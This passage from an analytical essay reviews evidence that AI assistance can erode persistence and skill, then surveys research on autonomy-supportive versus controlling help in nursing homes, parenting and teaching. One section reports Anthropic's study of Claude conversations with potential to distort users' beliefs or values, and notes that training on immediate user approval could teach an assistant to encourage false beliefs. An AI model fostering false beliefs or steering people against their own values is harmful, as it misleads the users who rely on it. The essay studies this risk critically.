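Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults. Some participants could use GPT-5, which already had the solutions, while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

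| Experiment | Solved: AI earlier | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI earlier | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass this filter by copying the AI's answers, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers avoided this bias by testing participants before the AI was available. The difference in the share of questions solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

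These scores reflect both skill and willingness to try. People are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, but pay didn't depend on correct answers, so a person who could have solved a problem had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, some of the drop might disappear if people had a reason to try.

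In the second experiment, people who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65% alone, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who hadn't used the AI solved 89%. But people chose how to use the AI, and the non-users did better than the group that never had it, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start.

A study of programmers found a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, while those who coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on finding errors. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. People also need to be able to find errors to check an assistant's suggestions,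 so losing that skill would make a stopping rule like Empower's less useful.

Other results are less negative. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) found no overall effect on learning in two experiments, though AI widened the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game with AI advice finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for people without it. They had no reliable advantage when they later played without the advice, but still rated their own success higher. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Since people chose whether to ask, part of the difference may be that those who asked needed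 more help to begin with.

There is less evidence of lasting loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of doctors at several centres who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. That would be a loss of skill the doctors already had, not just a missed chance to learn, but other things may have changed over the same period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming-contest site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. This fits the idea that AI can either replace practice or add to it, but the study can't establish the cause.

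An experiment could connect these findings to empowerment by randomly assigning beginners to the Empower assistant, an ordinary assistant or no assistant, then testing everyone without help some weeks later. Ellis and colleagues already recorded people working alone at the start of their study. They would need to add a new problem for people to solve alone at the end and a group that never had help.

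### When judgement changes instead of skill

A person can keep every skill and still let an assistant decide what to believe or do. *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's January 2026 study, counts people as disempowered if they come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Loss of skill alone doesn't count, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

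The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

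The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote, which they later regretted because it didn't sound like them. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

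Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users had already acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs. An assistant trained on immediate approval could therefore learn to encourage false beliefs. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones.

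It is unclear whether an empowerment reward would do better. Suppose a person could send any of eight messages but always sends the one the assistant drafts. Their potential empowerment is still 3 bits, as if they had chosen freely. Their effective empowerment would fall to 0 if the calculation included the assistant's draft, because the person's action would then add no information. But neither measure would detect a false belief. Someone who ends a relationship because an assistant confirmed a groundless suspicion has greatly changed their own future, and both measures count that as control.

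## Caregivers, parents and teachers: help that supports autonomy and help that controls

People who help others also have to choose between doing something for a person and leaving the person able to do it alone. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1970s, usually by recording how people feel and perform instead of counting the states those people can reach. Many use self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain when people act willingly and when they act under pressure.

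### Acting willingly and having options

According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. A person acts autonomously when they agree with what they are doing, because they enjoy it or see the point of it. An action is controlled when the person does it under pressure, whether from someone else or from their own guilt.

Autonomy-supportive help means taking the person's view seriously, giving reasons for requests and offering a choice where there is one. Controlling help means using threats, rewards, guilt or conditional affection to get the behaviour the helper wants. For example, a nurse supports a patient's autonomy by explaining why the patient should walk every day and asking what time would suit. If the nurse instead threatens to complain to the patient's daughter, that is controlling, even if the patient takes the same walk.

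Autonomy isn't the same as having many options. A patient with only one good treatment can accept it willingly, and a patient with ten can feel bullied into one of them. Autonomy also isn't the same as being left alone. A woman who can't wash herself acts autonomously when she asks an aide to do it, even though she relies on the aide. A father who never looks at his son's homework isn't controlling him, but he isn't supporting his autonomy either.

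In *Setting Limits on Children's Behavior*, Koestner, Ryan and colleagues (1984) varied children's autonomy without changing their options. They asked six- and seven-year-olds to paint a picture and keep the paints tidy. Some children heard the limits as orders. Others heard the same limits with reasons and an acknowledgement that making a mess can be fun. Both groups were allowed to do the same things with the paint, so their empowerment over it was the same. When the children were later free to do what they liked, those who had heard orders spent less time painting.

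People can also act willingly on someone else's choice. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave children word puzzles. White American children were most motivated when they chose the puzzles themselves, but Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen. When the mother chooses, the child has no control over which puzzle comes next, so the child's empowerment over that outcome is 0 bits. Self-determination theorists would attribute the result to these children agreeing with their mothers' choice.

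### A plant, a bird feeder and a visitor

The best-known experiment on giving people more control took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). At separate meetings, the home's administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. The fourth-floor residents also got a plant to look after and some decisions to make, including how to arrange their furniture (*Flipping Patients and Frames*). On the second floor, the staff watered the residents' plants.

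Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and well-being than those on the second. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness ratings rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These figures cover 45 people, about half of those eligible.

The researchers randomly assigned each message to one whole floor, so a kinder nurse or a stomach bug on one floor could have produced the difference. In a mailing-list exchange that Tollefsrud (2014) joined, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie defended the study partly because the people rating residents didn't know which message each resident had heard. That protects against biased ratings but not against differences between the floors. The fourth floor got the message, the choices and the plant together, so the study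 can't show which of them helped.

Rodin and Langer followed up after 18 months and found that 7 of 47 residents from the fourth floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 from the second. This became the project's most famous result, but they published the wrong *z*-score with it. Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* quotes the correction, which lowered the *z*-score from 3.14 to 1.73 and called for a more cautious interpretation. If the message made no difference, a *z*-score of at least 3.14 in either direction would occur in about 1 in 600 such studies, and one of at least 1.73 in about 1 in 12.

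Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, and the psychologist James Coyne considers any effect likely to be spurious. The correction doesn't establish that the effect was zero, because the counts are too small to settle the question. Even if each resident had been assigned separately, they would be consistent with anything from slightly more deaths on the fourth floor to about 30 percentage points fewer. Few later writers mention the problem. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and six of its correction.

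Banziger and Roush tried something similar in an Ohio nursing home, with a bird feeder instead of a plant. Residents in one group heard that they should make their own decisions, and each took charge of a feeder at their window. A second group heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility, and a third heard nothing. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* gives these averages for 40 residents, from two weeks before the messages to three weeks after:

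| Message | Residents' own happiness rating | Staff's rating of their happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for yourself, with a bird feeder | 4.07 to 5.42 | 5.86 to 7.43 |
| Your happiness is our responsibility | 3.61 to 3.69 | 4.92 to 5.84 |
| None | 3.83 to 3.67 | 4.50 to 6.25 |

The residents' own ratings clearly favour the bird feeder, but the staff's ratings rose slightly more for people who had heard no message. The residents' ratings show no sign that the message about staff responsibility did harm, compared with no message.

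Some of what these residents gained was empowerment in the formal sense, since a resident who can water a plant or let it die has 1 bit of control over whether it lives. But most of the message was about rights that residents on both floors may already have had. Being told about a right changes what people believe they can do without changing what they can do, and the usual calculation leaves out beliefs.

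For *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), Richard Schulz randomly assigned nursing-home residents to four groups, three of which received visits from students. Residents in the first group decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. The second group got visits on the same pattern but only knew about them in advance, the third got them unannounced, and the fourth had no visits. The residents who decided did better than those with unannounced visits or none, but so did the residents who only knew when to expect someone. Knowing the timetable gave them no influence over it, though it may have let them plan the rest of their day, which could count as control over something else. Schulz's results give no reason to think that control over the visits themselves produced the benefit.

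The visits ended with the study. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years, and in 1978 they reported that those who had been able to decide or predict the visits had declined, while the rest had stayed about the same. These residents had lost visitors they had come to count on, whereas someone whose unaided ability shrinks while they use an assistant loses a skill.

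### Staff who take over

In a 1982 experiment on direct help with a task, Jerry Avorn and Langer randomly assigned 72 nursing-home residents with an average age of 78 to three groups (the abstract appears in *induced disability in nursing home*, 2018). All of them did a simple jigsaw puzzle at the start and again at the end. In between, one group had four sessions with someone who helped them a lot with the puzzle, another had four sessions with someone who encouraged them but did little of the puzzle for them, and the third had no sessions.

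The residents who were helped did worse at the end than at the start, while those who were only encouraged improved. This is stronger evidence than the plant study because the researchers assigned individual residents, not whole floors, to the two conditions. Company alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had the same number of sessions. At least two explanations remain. The encouraged residents got more practice, and the helped residents may have concluded that they couldn't do the puzzle. Less practice would explain a smaller improvement, but it doesn't easily explain a decline over four sessions.

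Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed everyday care, which is less artificial than a puzzle session. In one home, observers followed 17 staff and 36 residents through morning care for 23 days and recorded 1,428 actions in order. Residents most often did something for themselves, such as washing or dressing, while staff most often supported dependence, for example by doing the task for the resident or discouraging an attempt to do it. When a resident did something independently, staff then supported dependence more often than independence.

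The replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, covered 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Staff usually responded when residents needed or accepted help with self-care, and usually did not respond when residents looked after themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependence-support script and the independence-ignore script.

She also pointed out that residents gain something from the first script. In a place where people are lonely, asking for help with a sleeve is a dependable way to get company. Suppose an aide comes nine times in ten when a resident asks for help with dressing, and one time in ten when she gets dressed alone. This gives her 0.53 bits of influence over whether the aide comes. Salge and Polani wanted robots to give people this kind of influence, but here the resident gets it through helplessness. The measure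 can't distinguish this aide from one with the odds reversed, who would give her just as many bits without giving her a reason to stop dressing herself.

These are observations, so they can't show that the staff made anyone dependent. Staff may step in because they know a resident had a bad night. However, the pattern in the replication was similar for residents in better and worse health, which is hard to explain if staff were mainly responding to need. In *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age*, Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994) then trained staff to notice and encourage what residents did for themselves. The trained staff did so more often, and their residents became more independent, which suggests that staff could change at least part of the dependence.

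### Children whose parents step in

In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Leonard, Martinez and colleagues first watched four- and five-year-olds work on a hard puzzle with their parents. The parents who took over more often also described their children as less persistent.

There are two possible explanations for that. Taking over may teach a child to give up, or a child who gives up may prompt a parent to take over. The second can produce a gap on its own, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 persistent children and 100 who struggle, and taking over has no effect on either group. Later, 80% of the persistent children and 40% of the strugglers stick with a new task. Parents take over for 20 of the persistent children and 60 of the strugglers. Of the 80 children whose parents took over, 40 stick with the new task, or 50%. Of the other 120, 80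 do, or 67%. Taking over therefore looks harmful, even though the example assumes it has no effect.

So Leonard and colleagues ran an experiment in which an adult took over for some children and not for others, regardless of how the children were doing. Children gave up sooner on the next task if the adult had solved their puzzle. This shows that taking over can reduce persistence, but not how much it contributed to the link between parents' taking over and children's persistence in the first study, because one session with a stranger may have a much larger or smaller effect than years with a parent.

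Most research on parenting has the same weakness as the first study. In 2024, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues combined more than 200 studies in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*. Children whose parents supported their autonomy tended to have higher well-being, and children whose parents used psychological control, such as guilt or withdrawing affection, tended to have more problems such as depression. The pattern held in different parts of the world, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Western families, but finding the same correlation in more countries doesn't show whether the parenting affects the child or the child affects the parenting. If the same child describes both the parent and their own mood, a bad mood could also affect both answers.

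Eva Pomerantz and Missa Eaton found direct evidence that struggling children get more controlling help. Their 2001 study, *Maternal Intrusive Support in the Academic Context*, followed schoolchildren and their mothers over time. Children who did badly at school worried their mothers, who then checked and helped with homework more often without being asked.

Teaching is easier to study experimentally. Cheon, Reeve and Moon (2012) randomly assigned some of 19 physical-education teachers in South Korea, who had 1,158 students between them, to training in autonomy support. Over the semester, the trained teachers' students reported more autonomous motivation and were more engaged in class. Because assignment was random, difficult students can't have caused the difference, but the sample of teachers was small and the students rated many of the outcomes themselves.

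Pressure to produce results can also make helpers more controlling. In *Effects of Performance Standards on Teaching Styles* (1982), Deci, Spiegel and colleagues asked people to teach a student to solve puzzles, and told some of them that they were responsible for making sure the student performed to a high standard. Those teachers talked more, gave more orders and left the student less room to work alone. Nobody had rewarded them for influencing the student. Being held responsible for the student's results was enough, since telling the student where the pieces go is the quickest way to get a puzzle solved.

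Rewarding the teacher for the student's empowerment would remove some of this pressure, because the teacher would get no extra credit when the student produced the right answer. But, like the obedient driver in the eight-room building, a teacher who solved any puzzle on request would score as well as one whose students could solve puzzles alone, unless someone tested the students without the teacher.

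### Help between groups

A helper may also have a reason to keep somebody dependent. The social psychologist Arie Nadler developed this idea in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002). A helper who gives autonomy-oriented help assumes that people can solve a problem themselves and gives them the means to do it, while one who gives dependency-oriented help assumes that they can't and gives them the complete solution. For example, explaining how to solve a maths problem is autonomy-oriented, and giving the answer is dependency-oriented.

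Nadler's terms describe what the recipient gets, while Deci and Ryan's describe whether the helper puts pressure on them. Help that teaches a method can still be controlling, as when a teacher bullies a class into learning it, and a friend can kindly give away an answer without applying any pressure.

When a higher-status group gives a lower-status group complete solutions, it shows that it has something the other group lacks and keeps the other group from gaining it. Nadler argued that members of the higher-status group are especially inclined to give this kind of help when their position is insecure. With Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Ben-David, he tested part of this argument in *Defensive Helping* (2009). People who identified strongly with their own group gave more help to another group when that group's success threatened their own group's standing. If they had been responding only to need,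 we would expect them to give less help to a group that was doing well.

Recipients seem to notice when help would make them dependent. Nadler and Samer Halabi (2006), in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, ran experiments with groups created in the laboratory and with Arab and Jewish Israelis. Members of the lower-status group were less willing to take help from the higher-status group when the status difference seemed open to change, particularly if they identified strongly with their own group and the help would make them dependent. Someone who turns down such help gives up options now, so a measure with a short horizon would count the refusal as a mistake, even though refusing may protect the group's chance of becoming equal.

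Dependency-oriented help resembles what a reward for influence favours, and the dungeon enemy that healed the player is an extreme case. Status is different from influence, however. If a rich region teaches a poor one to build its own water pumps, the poor region gains options and the rich one loses none. Unlike these options, rank is rivalrous, since one region can rise only if another falls. People who care about rank may therefore refuse to share a skill even when they would lose no options by sharing it. A calculation based only on each side's own options would not predict this refusal.

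An observer can't infer a helper's motive from the help alone. A volunteer who brings meals to people after a flood is giving dependency-oriented help, and so is a group that helps because it wants to keep its higher status. Evidence of a status motive has to come from a comparison, as in Nadler's experiments, where helpers gave more help when their standing was under greater threat.

### When people need direct help

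Direct help is better than teaching when a need is urgent, as when people need food after a flood, or when a mistake would be dangerous or permanent. A parent who grabs a child running towards a road takes over completely and removes an option, but the child keeps far more future options than if a car had hit them. Self-determination theory and a long-horizon empowerment reward both support grabbing the child. According to the theory, the parent can also explain afterwards.

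Even without an emergency, people often need structure, meaning clear expectations, guidance and feedback. Structure and autonomy support can go together, though researchers have sometimes treated them as opposites. In *Engaging Students in Learning Activities*, Jang, Reeve and Deci (2010) had observers rate 133 high-school teachers on both. Teachers who gave more of one tended to give more of the other, and students were more engaged when they had both. As with the paint, a teacher can set firm rules without pressuring students. This study was also observational, so engaged students may have made it easier for their teachers to do both well.

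Behaviorist Book Club's *Design of living environments for nursing-home residents* summarizes a 1975 experiment in which McClannahan and colleagues put puzzles and other materials in a nursing-home lounge. Few residents touched them. Participation roughly tripled when staff invited people to try something, and the researchers withdrew the invitations and brought them back to check that they had caused the increase. An assistant rewarded for potential empowerment would have stopped after providing the materials, because they already widened what residents could do. Effective empowerment would at least have reflected how little the materials were used, but it wouldn't have shown whether residents were uninterested or just needed to be asked.

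Larger trials have tried to preserve independence by combining structure, direct care and encouragement. A teaching hospital randomly assigned 651 patients aged 70 or over to its usual wards or to a special unit. The unit had handrails, uncluttered hallways and large clocks, and staff encouraged patients to look after themselves and planned early for their return home. Patients from the unit were better able to manage basic activities when they left, and 14% went to long-term care institutions, compared with 22% of the others. Handrails and clear hallways literally increase empowerment, because they let a frail person reach more of the building. But the trial tested the whole package, which also included closer review of medicines and procedures, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from greater independence.

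A trial of 682 people in 41 New Zealand care homes was less encouraging. Nurses helped about half of them to set a goal and build practice towards it into their daily routine. The rest had social visits, which is a stricter comparison than no programme at all. Over a year, the programme brought small benefits at most to residents with normal cognition and none to those with poor cognition, who became more likely to show signs of depression. Asking more of people isn't always good for them, and some of those who get the most direct help do need it.

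Temporary help avoids part of this conflict. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross named it scaffolding in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), after watching a tutor help 30 children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid. The tutor mostly had to show the youngest children how the blocks fitted together. Older children needed mainly spoken hints, and the tutor left them alone when they were doing well. Two years later, Wood and colleagues compared teaching strategies in an experiment. The best strategy was to give more specific help after a failure and less after a success. Children taught this way could do more of the task alone afterwards than children who got only general encouragement, only demonstrations, or a mixture that ignored how they were doing.

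The poor result for general encouragement seems to conflict with the nursing-home puzzle, where encouragement beat extensive help. The difference may be that adults in their seventies have usually done jigsaws before, whereas a small child has never seen this pyramid and can't learn how it fits together from encouragement alone. The rule works in both cases without the helper having to decide in advance which one applies, because a person who can manage soon succeeds and then gets less help. But the helper has to wait long enough to see whether the person can manage. An aide with ten people to dress before breakfast may not have that time, and dressing someone herself always looks quicker that morning.
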